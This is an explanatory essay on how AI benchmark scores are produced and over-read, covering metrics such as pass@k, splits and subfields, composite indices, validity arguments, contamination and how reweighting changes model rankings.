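# Over-reading a single AI benchmark score, and why results are reported by split and by subfield

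## Benchmarks, splits and headline scores

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that different systems attempt under stated rules, so that people can compare the results. Researchers use benchmarks to follow progress, and companies use the scores to advertise new models. The public usually sees a result as a single number, such as 72% on a mathematics test, and readers often take that number as a measure of the whole ability in the test's name. Over-reading a score means drawing a conclusion about a model's abilities that the score does not support, and people can over-read a low score as easily as a high one. One remedy that benchmark designers propose is to publish results separately by difficulty, type of task or subject area. Whether that helps depends on how the single number is produced.

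### Items, answers, graders and setups

*Benchmarks 101* (2025), a primer from the Aspen Institute's technology policy program, Aspen Digital, describes a typical benchmark as two datasets, one of prompts and one of expected answers. An item is a single question or task, and a trial is a single attempt at an item, according to the official definitions in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on methods for testing AI.

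People write the expected answers, also called reference answers, and sometimes get them wrong. Aspen Digital gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of graduate-level questions in which researchers found wrong or unsupportable answers to about 30% of the biology and chemistry items. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the research institute Epoch AI's results page for a benchmark of very hard mathematics, lists a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

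A grader then decides whether a model's response matches the reference answer. For multiple-choice questions, a short script that looks for a letter after the word "Answer" is enough. For open answers, evaluators often use a second language model as the judge. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a mathematics benchmark with problems up to research level, gives its judge model only the reference answer and the model's final answer, not the question or the working.

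Grading rules can affect a benchmark score. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, includes the prompt for a judge model that served as backup to a grading script on a school mathematics competition. The prompt permits only trivial simplifications, and one of its worked examples marks 3245/5 and 649 as different answers, with a note that they are equal. In September 2026 the firm raised the time limit for grading one coding test from 60 to 300 seconds because slow but correct programs had failed under the old limit. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) gives zero credit for missing answers and grader timeouts, and keeps both in the denominator.

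The remaining ingredient is the test setup: the wording of the prompts, the tools the model may use, its token budget (how much text it may produce), its reasoning effort (how long it works before answering) and the software that runs the test. The setup can matter more than the choice of model. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the language model LLaMA 65B had two published scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, of 63.7 and 48.8. The scores differed because of the evaluation software. NAAIMES adds that the company hosting a model can also affect its score, since hosts may run the same model with different numerical precision or a shorter context (the text a model can take in at once).

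### From attempts to a percentage

A metric is the rule that turns graded attempts into a number. The simplest is accuracy, the share of items answered correctly. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so evaluators often let it try each item several times and then choose how to combine the results into a score.

Suppose there are $N$ items and $k$ attempts at each, and let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if attempt $j$ at item $i$ is correct and 0 if it is not. Two metrics are common:

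$$\text{avg@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} c_{ij}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\, c_{ij}$$

The first is the average share of attempts that succeed. The second is the share of items that the model solves at least once. A toy benchmark of four items, with three attempts at each, is enough to pull them apart (1 marks a correct attempt):

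| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | avg@3 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 3/12 = 25% | 3/4 = 75% |
| Model B | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3/12 = 25% | 1/4 = 25% |

Models A and B both score 25% by avg@3, although A solves three of the four items at least once and B solves one. A's developer could truthfully announce either 25% or 75%, the share of items A solves at least once in three attempts.

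Evaluators can also estimate pass@k from a larger number of attempts, $n$. *Beyond Pass@k* credits the method to the researchers who introduced Codex, an early code-writing model: as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains, they wanted an estimate that would not swing with the luck of a few samples. If $c$ of the $n$ attempts at an item are correct, the chance that $k$ attempts drawn at random from them include at least one correct one is

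$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

and pass@k is the average of this over all items. For each of Model A's first three items, $n = 3$ and $c = 1$, so the value for $k = 2$ is $1 - 1/3 = 2/3$, and pass@2 over the four items is 50%. For $k = 1$ the formula gives 25%, which is just avg@3. That is why *N-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, can use the mean over 32 attempts as its estimate of pass@1. So Model A scores 25%, 50% or 75% as $k$ goes from one to three, and nothing about the model has changed. Model B stays at 25% throughout. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent of one another.

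The right metric depends on how the model will be used. A programmer who can run tests on each attempt and throw away the failures cares about something like pass@k. Someone who will act on the first answer needs avg@k, and someone who needs the answer to be right every time may prefer pass^k, the share of items on which all $k$ attempts succeed. (Model A scores 0% on pass^k and Model B scores 25%.) NAAIMES warns evaluators that the choice of metric affects what they are measuring, and evaluators do choose differently. For VIALS, a set of 161 questions about scientific images, its maker, Handshake AI, leads with average accuracy over three runs, while Artificial Analysis also runs the questions three times but leads with pass^3. The two also use different judge models, and Artificial Analysis lets the model run code, while Handshake AI's main test does not.

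Real models behave a little like Model A. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on what were then 48 very hard problems, one through OpenAI's web app and one through Epoch AI's own software. Each run solved six problems (13%), but not the same six. Together they solved eight, so pass@2 was 17%.

### Parts of a benchmark, and sums of several

A split is a part of a benchmark that evaluators score separately. FrontierMath has two kinds. Epoch AI sorts its 338 problems by difficulty, with 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 exceptionally hard ones in Tier 4. It also sorts them by access: twelve problems are public and the rest are private, and unless Epoch AI states otherwise its scores come from the private ones. A split can also follow the type of task, for instance by keeping trick questions apart from ordinary ones. (Machine-learning researchers use the same word for the division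 of a dataset into training and test portions, which is a different thing.)

A subfield score covers the items in one subject area, such as number theory or geometry. Unless someone reweights them, subfields count toward the overall score in proportion to their number of items. If half the items in a mathematics benchmark are number theory, that subfield carries half the weight in the overall score.

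Evaluators also combine scores from several benchmarks or splits into one number, called a composite index, which requires a rule for combining them. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* uses the simplest rule, a plain average that gives four benchmarks equal weight regardless of size. Artificial Analysis sets weights by hand. The November 2026 version of its Intelligence Index covers nine evaluations under four headings (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each heading worth a quarter. A set of 40 physics problems and a set of 1,000 exam questions each make up 10% of the index, so one physics problem moves it as much as 25 exam questions. There may be good reasons for this weighting, but a reader of the index would not guess it.

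The tests in the index also change. The current versions of all nine evaluations entered it in September 2026 or later, so an index score from January 2026 comes from different tests, even though the index has the same name.

Epoch AI uses a statistical method to calculate its own composite score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that each model has one underlying level of capability and fits a curve for each benchmark that links this level to the expected score. It estimates the benchmarks' difficulty from how the same models did on different tests, rather than setting it by hand. Epoch AI chose the scale arbitrarily, giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 150, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful.

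Any of these numbers can become the headline score, the number people use to announce and remember a result. It may be an average over all items, the score on the hardest split, or an index that combines nine tests.

### Tracing one number to its source

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, who gathered about 100,000 published results, observe that reports typically flatten an evaluation into a model, a benchmark name and a score. They propose to give every score an address with five levels instead:

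- Family: a group of related benchmarks.
- Composite: a named collection that presents several benchmarks together. Not every benchmark belongs to one.
- Benchmark: a single test with a defined dataset and scoring method.
- Split: a part of that benchmark. Reuel and colleagues count subject areas as splits too.
- Metric: the scoring rule.

Their example is the claim "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH". MATH is a collection of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, but the 0.994 is the accuracy on one split, labeled "advanced-math", of a 500-item subset called MATH-500. The score is listed under Artificial Analysis within the MATH family.

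Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, were training models on MATH and worried about over-fitting to its 7,500 training problems, so they added 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems to the training data and tested only on the other 500. They had picked those 500, now known as MATH-500, uniformly at random. The mix of subjects and difficulty levels is representative of the full test set, so "0.994 on MATH" is defensible shorthand. The "advanced-math" label is more puzzling, but it probably covers all 500 problems, because Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* gives 99.4% as the score on MATH-500 without singling out any part.

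Reuel and colleagues record the test setup in fields separate from the five levels, so scores can differ even when all five levels are the same. They found three organizations reporting GPT-5 scores on MATH-500 that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, and they think differences in setup are the likely cause. The 99.4% score is for GPT-5 on its "High" setting.

A score can mislead even when it is reported with its benchmark, split and subfield. One cause is contamination, which means that test items, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out, and score much higher than it would on new problems of the same kind.

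A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. On MATH-500, GPT-5 scored 99.4% and two older models scored 99.2%, a difference of one problem in 500. Artificial Analysis had dropped the test from its index two days before GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

The same model scores much lower on another mathematics test. Epoch AI's results page, *GPT-5*, lists its score as 22% on the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4, where the best model now scores 100%. The 99.4% and 22% scores can both be correct.

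NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary of work at the US standards agency, distinguishes two things that a benchmark score might estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular items in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions. Most people who hear "0.994 on MATH" want to know something broader than either, which is whether the model is good at mathematics.

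## From a score to a claim about ability

A capability claim is a statement about what a model can do beyond the items it attempted. Over-reading is a mistake in drawing such a claim from a score, so it can happen even when the score is correct.

Suppose a model solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The problems are new, the developer did not tune the model for them, and the grader makes no mistakes. It would still over-read the score to conclude that the model has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, contrast that claim with a smaller one, that the model can also solve textbook linear algebra questions. They think olympiad results are reasonable evidence for the smaller claim. That is a little generous for a school contest, but the smaller claim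 certainly goes less far beyond the score.

Contamination, gaming and scoring errors differ from over-reading because they affect the score itself. Gaming is deliberate, as when a developer tunes a model to a test's format or publishes only the best of many runs. A scoring error is an answer marked incorrectly. A reader who knows about any of these faults can still interpret the score correctly, for instance by saying only that the model got 90% on questions it had probably seen. More often the reader does not know and over-reads the score. New private questions address contamination and a better grader addresses marking errors, but neither stops a reader from treating a score on olympiad problems as a measure of ability in all of mathematics.

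### Validating an interpretation

Psychologists faced this problem decades earlier because they could not directly measure attributes such as anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called such an attribute a construct, meaning something that researchers postulate and assume test performance reflects. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, whereas accuracy on the questions in one textbook can be measured directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct, so it applies to the interpretation rather than the test. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," and the same test can yield both valid and invalid inferences.

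In their invented example, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. Anyone who only wants to predict sweating can stop there. A researcher who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to address rival explanations, such as academic ambition, and so collects more correlations. The test correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, which fits the anxiety explanation. Its correlations with social class and career aims are negligible, which counts against ambition.

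Messick (1995) likewise wrote in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of what test scores mean, not of the test, and extended the idea to the actions people take because of the scores.

None of this tells a tester which evidence to collect first. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, proposed a way to decide: write out the argument that leads from the score to the conclusion, and then examine the assumptions that look most doubtful. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to the method, lists four inferences in such an argument. For a benchmark they become four premises:

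- Scoring: the grader marked the answers rightly.
- Generalization: the items represent their kind, so the model would do about as well on others like them.
- Extrapolation: success on such items carries over to the ability named in the claim.
- Decision: the claim is strong enough for what someone is going to do with it.

The claim "GPQA shows graduate-level reasoning" is a good test case. GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Salaudeen and colleagues cite Anthropic, which presented it in 2024 as a proxy for graduate-level reasoning. They examine claims of different breadth using only the evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA, so other studies may have filled some of the gaps they find.

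### Scoring

Scoring typically fails because reference answers are wrong, the grading script is faulty, or a judge model is too strict or too lenient. Evidence that supports a score includes experts re-marking a sample of responses, agreement between graders, and checks on any software that extracts the final answer. GPQA's scoring is fairly reliable because multiple-choice answers are easy to mark. But the answer key still has to be right, and a model can pick the right option by luck or elimination.

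Open answers are harder to mark. In HealthBench Professional, a judge model grades responses in 525 medical conversations against 1,135 physician-written criteria, each worth a number of points. Some criteria bundle several requirements, with wording such as "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, split each bundle into separate criteria, dividing its points equally, and had the same judge regrade the same responses.

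If a criterion is worth 6 points and meeting any one of its three alternatives is enough, a response that meets one gets 6 points under the original rule and 2 after the split. If all three are required and the response meets two, its score rises from 0 to 4. Splitting should therefore lower scores on "at least one" bundles and raise them on "all" bundles. Scores did change this way, whereas a stricter judge alone would have lowered both.

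When Dixit and Hosseini split every bundle, the scores of all six models fell, by 1.7 to 2.9 points under one judge model and by 0.6 to 2.2 under another. The models' ranking did not change. On a mental-health benchmark, where many more of the "at least one" bundles were penalties, splitting mostly raised the scores.

This does not make the original scores wrong, because a physician who writes "at least one of the following" may mean exactly that, as Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge. But a few points of each score depended on a choice that most readers never see. The claim that one of these models beats another still holds after the change, but a claim that a model has passed some fixed mark might not.

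### Generalization

Statisticians have worked out the step from the items in a benchmark to others of the same kind better than any other part of the argument. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply Kane's approach to machine learning and write this step in terms of errors. For a model $f$ and a benchmark $D$ of questions $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, let $\ell$ be 1 when the model's answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. Then

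$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i}\ell(f(x_i), y_i) \qquad\qquad R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

The left side is the error rate on the benchmark, and the right side is the expected error rate on new questions from the same source. They correspond to NIST's benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The benchmark error rate is a good estimate of the expected error rate if the items are independent of the model (nobody trained it on them, for example), are drawn independently at random from a single source, and are numerous enough. Weaker conditions sometimes suffice, usually with a wider margin of error.

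Contamination breaks the independence condition. Failures of random drawing are harder to notice, and they arise because benchmark makers seldom have a complete list of possible questions to draw from. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 17.1% used any random sampling, while 12.3% relied entirely on data already at hand. They mention AIME, a school mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict performance on larger numbers.

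GPQA benefits from having questions written by experts. Experts also score higher on them than non-experts, which suggests that the questions require specialized knowledge. But they may leave out some topics and overweight others, and Salaudeen and colleagues recommend mapping them systematically against the subjects. If the mapping showed good coverage, a high score would support the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. That is a substantial claim, but a claim of "graduate-level reasoning" goes well beyond it.

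### Extrapolation

When extrapolation fails, it is usually because the test covers only part of the claimed ability, a problem Messick calls construct underrepresentation. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) made this criticism of some of the best-known benchmarks of the time in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The position paper argues from the history and design of benchmarks and reports no experiment. Its title comes from a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world, and finds that the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues think a benchmark of "language understanding" or "visual understanding" has the same flaw, because any dataset is finite, specific and tied to a context. They accept that such benchmarks are useful but object to presenting them as measures of general ability.

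A poll of a thousand well-chosen people can represent a whole country because pollsters can say who belongs to the population. But nobody has a list of everything that counts as understanding language, so nobody can draw a fair sample from it. Evidence that a model understands language therefore has to come from something other than sampling.

Adding more items of the same kind does not help much either. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. This fits both the hypothesis that emeralds are green and the hypothesis that they are "grue", meaning green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Similarly, correct answers to legal questions could come from general legal reasoning, skill at answering questions about a supplied text, or recognition of patterns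 in questions from familiar sources. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator needs a task on which they predict different results, such as a research request that requires finding the current law.

A high GPQA score could come from graduate-level reasoning, or mostly from remembering a great deal of graduate-level science. The GPQA researchers tried to separate the two by comparing models with people who could use Google, but the time limit on those people may have made the questions harder in ways unrelated to reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues found no evidence in the GPQA paper that scores correlate with other tests of reasoning. To distinguish reasoning from memory, they suggest collecting such correlations and using factor analysis, a statistical method for inferring a few underlying abilities from many scores.

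If GPQA scores turned out to predict scores on real PhD qualifying exams, a user who cared about those exams could rely on GPQA scores without settling what reasoning is. Using GPQA scores to predict any other outcome would require checking that outcome too.

So the evidence for the claim "GPQA shows graduate-level reasoning" supports the scoring step and most of the generalization step, but not the extrapolation step. A given model may still reason at a graduate level, but its GPQA score isn't enough to establish that.

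### Decision

In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) insists that validating an interpretation of a score does not validate its use. His main example of a decision based on scores is a college that uses an algebra test to place students in either calculus or a remedial course. Even if the test measured algebra perfectly, the policy would fail if students could manage calculus without algebra, if the pass mark were in the wrong place, or if the remedial course taught them nothing.

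Suppose a hospital picks a model to suggest diagnoses because it did well on GPQA. Salaudeen and colleagues trace the steps from GPQA to scientific reasoning, then to medical reasoning, and then to accurate diagnosis, each of which needs its own evidence. The hospital would also need to know how the finished product behaves and whether its doctors catch the errors. A trial with the hospital's own doctors and cases would be better evidence than any number of science questions.

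Even good evidence for every step may not add up. Reynolds writes the problem as

$$\text{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \text{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \text{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are two inferences, "Warr" means that the evidence for an inference is sufficient, and $C_2 \circ C_1$ is the result of making one inference after the other. Imagine one study showing that a model answers questions about legal texts accurately, and another showing that a law firm's attorneys produce sound memos when they review the drafts of an AI tool. Both can be right. They still do not form a chain, because the second study concerns a different system, with people checking its work. The phrase "legal reasoning" in both reports hides the gap. Reynolds also gives a real case of a gap between evidence and claim: vendors of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations because of how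 they had built them, and a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a paper on measuring AI prices relative to quality, applies the four inferences to its own capability scale. Extrapolation passed. Decision also passed, although the effect had the opposite sign from the one expected. Generalization was "not established", and scoring, which the paper defines broadly as whether a score reflects the capability it is meant to measure, failed. Six of the nine testable benchmarks worked differently for older and newer models, a pattern that can arise when newer models have seen the questions. The extrapolation result is less reassuring than it sounds, because part of the evidence is that capability on the scale rises with release date, with a rank correlation of 0.88 across 757 models. Newer models tend to score higher on most tests,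 so many flawed scales would pass that check. The scale also tracked two outside criteria, which is better evidence. But Kane's rule is that strong evidence for one part of an argument does not make up for weakness in another, and by that rule the scoring failure matters most.

### How often benchmark makers supply the evidence

Bean and colleagues started their review with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. They searched the titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. A language model screened these down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

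| What the benchmark's makers provided | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| A definition of what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The definitions are weaker than the first row suggests, since the reviewers judged 47.8% of them contested. About four in ten benchmarks also reused data from earlier benchmarks or from human exams (Bean and colleagues give 42.6% in one place and 38.2% in another, and seem to count slightly different things). Reuse makes contamination more likely, and it means the benchmark uses questions that someone else wrote for another purpose.

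These figures have limits. One reviewer coded most of the papers, and on the 46 that two people coded, agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside these conferences. The reviewers recorded only what each paper reported, so a benchmark with no validity argument could still be a good measure. The 16% figure is the hardest to excuse, because computing an error bar takes little work.

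Bean and colleagues also examined in detail GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school word problems. They judged it generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but had more doubts about extrapolating from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

### Low scores

People also over-read low scores, concluding that a model lacks an ability when it only failed a test under particular conditions. One cause is what Messick called construct-irrelevant difficulty. For example, a history exam written in dense prose will make poor readers look ignorant of history. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required answers in a structured format, which is itself difficult for some models. They recommend testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries, so that a misplaced bracket does not count as a failure to reason.

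The rest of the test setup can have the same effect. A reader who saw only the lower of LLaMA 65B's two published MMLU scores would have underrated the model. A token budget can also make a capable model appear to fail. If the model has to stop halfway through a long proof, a grader that treats missing answers as wrong will give it zero, although it might have finished with twice the budget. Repeated attempts can help to show whether a model is able to do a task that it usually fails. Bean and colleagues cite an evaluation by Phuong and colleagues in which the best results came from responses that the model was unlikely to produce, so it could do the tasks but would seldom have solved them on a single try.

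A claim about ability also depends on when the score was recorded. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) collected official results for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 52 benchmarks. At least one model had reached 80% on 27 of them. Among the other 25, 15 dated from 2025, eight from 2024, and only two were older, so a low score for the best models mostly meant that the test was new. Deveci and Ataman expected models to pass many of the remaining benchmarks within a year or two. The claim that AI cannot do the kind of mathematics in FrontierMath Tier 4 did not stay true, even though GPT-5's 22% is still a correct record of how it scored.

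Researchers sometimes attribute poor results to the task rather than the model. In the Fragile Families Challenge, teams tried to predict how young people's lives would turn out, and every model did poorly. Some researchers wondered whether such outcomes are unpredictable in principle. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that this conclusion requires ruling out more ordinary explanations, such as too little data or data that left out something important about the families.

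A high score is generally stronger evidence of ability than a low score is of inability. One clean success on a hard problem proves that a model can solve it at least some of the time, but one failure proves very little, and even a hundred failures under the same setup may be due to the setup. Evaluators can reasonably conclude that models lack an ability once they have tried larger budgets, other formats and repeated attempts and the score has barely moved, though this conclusion applies only to the models they tested.

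### Every measurement extrapolates

A skeptic could object that this standard would rule out measurement in general, since people give tests to learn about more than the test itself. A benchmark score that described only performance on the benchmark's own questions would not help anyone choose a model. Kane, in a passage that Freiesleben and Zezulka quote, acknowledges that almost all interpretations of test scores go beyond the observations. He also grants that more ambitious claims tend to be more useful.

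Cronbach and Meehl's history of the thermometer gives the skeptic a stronger argument. People first trusted the thermometer mainly because it roughly agreed with what felt hot to the touch. It then proved more consistent than touch, physicists eventually explained why, and nobody now corrects a thermometer by touch. A benchmark could follow the same path, and critics who fault it for disagreeing with expert opinion would then be judging the better measure by the worse one. There is also some evidence that benchmark results carry over. Deveci and Ataman found that when models improved on one benchmark, they generally improved on others that test the same type of reasoning.

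Salaudeen and colleagues accept extrapolation, but they ask for more evidence as the gap between the measurement and the claim widens and as the possible harm from a mistake grows. They accept light evidence for a claim about reasoning if the model will play puzzle games, but want stringent conditions and independent replication if it will be used for medical triage. The same score and claim can therefore justify one decision but not another.

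The proportional standard seems right, and it is compatible with the thermometer story. People came to trust thermometers because different observers got the same readings, melting points came out the same each time, and a theory explained the result. Few benchmarks have comparable evidence, and many fall out of use before anyone could collect it. But the proportional standard lacks a scale. Salaudeen and colleagues describe their ratings of the GPQA claims as subjective and leave it to the people involved to decide how much risk to accept. Two careful people could therefore agree on everything a GPQA score shows and still disagree about whether the hospital should use the model.

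## What an average hides and what it keeps

Most headline scores are averages. A GPQA score combines easy and hard questions from three sciences, so a hospital that saw only the total could not tell whether a model was weak in biology. Any headline score built from splits has the form

$$S = \sum_s w_s S_s \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_s w_s = 1$$

where $S_s$ is the score on split $s$ and $w_s$ is its weight, which in a plain average over items is the split's share of the items.

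### Two models with the same average

Suppose a benchmark has 80 easy items and 20 hard ones, and two new models, A and B, both take it.

| | Easy split (80 items) | Hard split (20 items) | Average over items | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 20% | 76% | 55% |
| Model B | 80% | 60% | 76% | 70% |

On a benchmark with 80 easy items and 20 hard ones, Model A solves 72 of the easy items and 4 of the hard ones, while Model B solves 64 and 12. Both score 76% overall, but if the two splits count equally, B leads by 15 points, with 70% to A's 55%.

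Let $w$ be the weight of the easy split. A's lead over B, in percentage points, is then

$$10w - 40(1 - w) = 50w - 40$$

which is zero when $w$ is exactly 0.8. Above that A leads, and below it B does. With 90 easy items and 10 hard ones, A would win by 83% to 78%. With 70 and 30, B would win by 74% to 69%.

The benchmark may have 80 easy items and 20 hard ones only because easy items take less work to write. But anyone who picks a model by its average score is treating the easy split as four times as important as the hard one. That might suit a homework helper but would be a poor choice for a research assistant. Weighting the splits equally is also a judgment about their importance, so it is no more neutral.

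A model that leads on every split also leads on the average, whatever the weights. B would have done so if it had scored 91% on the easy split. This assumes that both models take the same items. If they take different mixes, a model can lead on each split and still have the lower average, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Weights also matter less when a model's lead is about the same size on every split. In the example, A is 10 points ahead on one split and 40 behind on the other, so each percentage point of weight shifted between the splits changes the gap between the averages by half a point. If A's margin had differed by only 5 points between the splits, reweighting would hardly have changed the gap.

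Changes to a composite index can change how models rank. At the end of September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon 53 points on the Intelligence Index, one more than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Version 5 of the index, which uses a different mix of tests, followed in late October. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists Argon at 50 points on that version and Sol at 55. Argon went from one point ahead to five behind in a month, with no change to either model. The firm also changes how much each test counts. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that it had reweighted the index toward agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools.

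### A benchmark as a distribution of difficulty

"Easy" and "hard" are crude categories. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, replace them with a continuous scale from 0 to 1. Each item sits at some point on the scale, and the benchmark score is the average of the model's expected performance at those points. A user who cares about a different mix of difficulties has a different average in mind, which they call the target. Their main theorem limits how far apart the two can be:

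$$|D_B - D_\mu| \le L \cdot W_1(\nu_B, \mu)$$

$D_B$ is one model's lead over another on the benchmark, and $D_\mu$ is its lead under the user's target mix $\mu$. The benchmark's distribution of difficulty is $\nu_B$. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ measures how much of the benchmark's weight would have to move along the difficulty scale, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. $L$ is an upper bound on how quickly the lead can change as items get harder. If $D_\mu$ is larger than the right-hand side, the benchmark is certain to rank the two models correctly.

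If the easy items in the earlier example are at 0 and the hard ones at 1, and B's lead rises in a straight line from −10 to 40 points between them, then $L$ is 50. A user who wants equal numbers of easy and hard items would have to move 30% of the weight from the easy items to the hard ones, a distance of 1, so $W_1$ is 0.3. By the theorem, the error is at most 15 points. The actual error equals this limit, because B's lead is zero on the benchmark and 15 points under the user's mix.

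Applying the theorem to a real benchmark requires an estimate of each item's difficulty. The share of models that fail an item is a tempting measure, but a failure by a strong model is better evidence of difficulty than a failure by a weak one. Sun and colleagues therefore use item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimate test-takers' abilities and items' difficulties together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest version, the probability that model $j$ solves item $i$ is

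$$\Pr(Y_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(\theta_j - b_i) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The model's ability is $\theta_j$ and the item's difficulty is $b_i$. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One unit of extra ability raises the chance to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%. A fitting procedure searches for the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the answers at once.

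For most of the 25 benchmarks they examined, Sun and colleagues ran 12 language models of widely varying strength, with up to 32 attempts at each item. For agent benchmarks, they used existing results from larger groups of models. They then measured how far each benchmark was from an even spread of difficulty. Ten of the 25 were at least 0.10 away, meaning that their items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty scale to be evenly spread. MATH-500 was 0.164 away.

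They also found that eight benchmarks had a stretch with no items covering at least a tenth of the scale. The 2024 edition of AIME, the school contest, has 30 questions, and its five largest gaps together cover half the scale. A second theorem shows that if a model improves only within a stretch no wider than a benchmark's largest gap, then in the worst case no statistical test on that benchmark can detect the improvement, however often evaluators repeat the run. So a developer who sees a flat score during training may wrongly conclude that the model has stopped improving.

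An even spread is only a default. Sun and colleagues justify it by showing that it is the only mix guaranteed to preserve two models' average difference over the scale when you have no idea where they differ. They accept an uneven benchmark when the unevenness matches its purpose. A school test, for example, should probably have many easy questions. Difficulty also has no natural unit, so the same items could look evenly spread on one scale and bunched on another. The distances therefore show how much room there is for a misleading ranking, but not whether any particular ranking is wrong.

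### Second place with a 59% guessing rate

Difficulty is only one of the things an average combines. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 17, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Astra scored 62, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.

One of the nine tests in the index, AA-Omniscience, has 3,000 factual questions and lets a model decline to answer. It measures accuracy, which is the share of questions the model gets right, and what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, which is how often the model guesses when it does not know the answer. GPT-6.2 Astra was second on accuracy, again behind Claude Fable 5.2, but at maximum effort it guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026)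 gives late-October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Argon.

The guessing rate counts toward the index, but Artificial Analysis gives it a weight of only 5%. GPT-6.2 Astra earns 41% of the available credit for not guessing, and Carbon earns 89%. That 48-point difference is worth 2.4 points on the index, less than Astra gains over Carbon on the other components. If the weight rose to about 9%, with the other weights shrinking in proportion, the two models would tie. The published scores are rounded, so the exact weight that produces a tie could be anywhere from 7% to 11%. A company that wants a model to look up facts for customers might well give guessing more weight than that.

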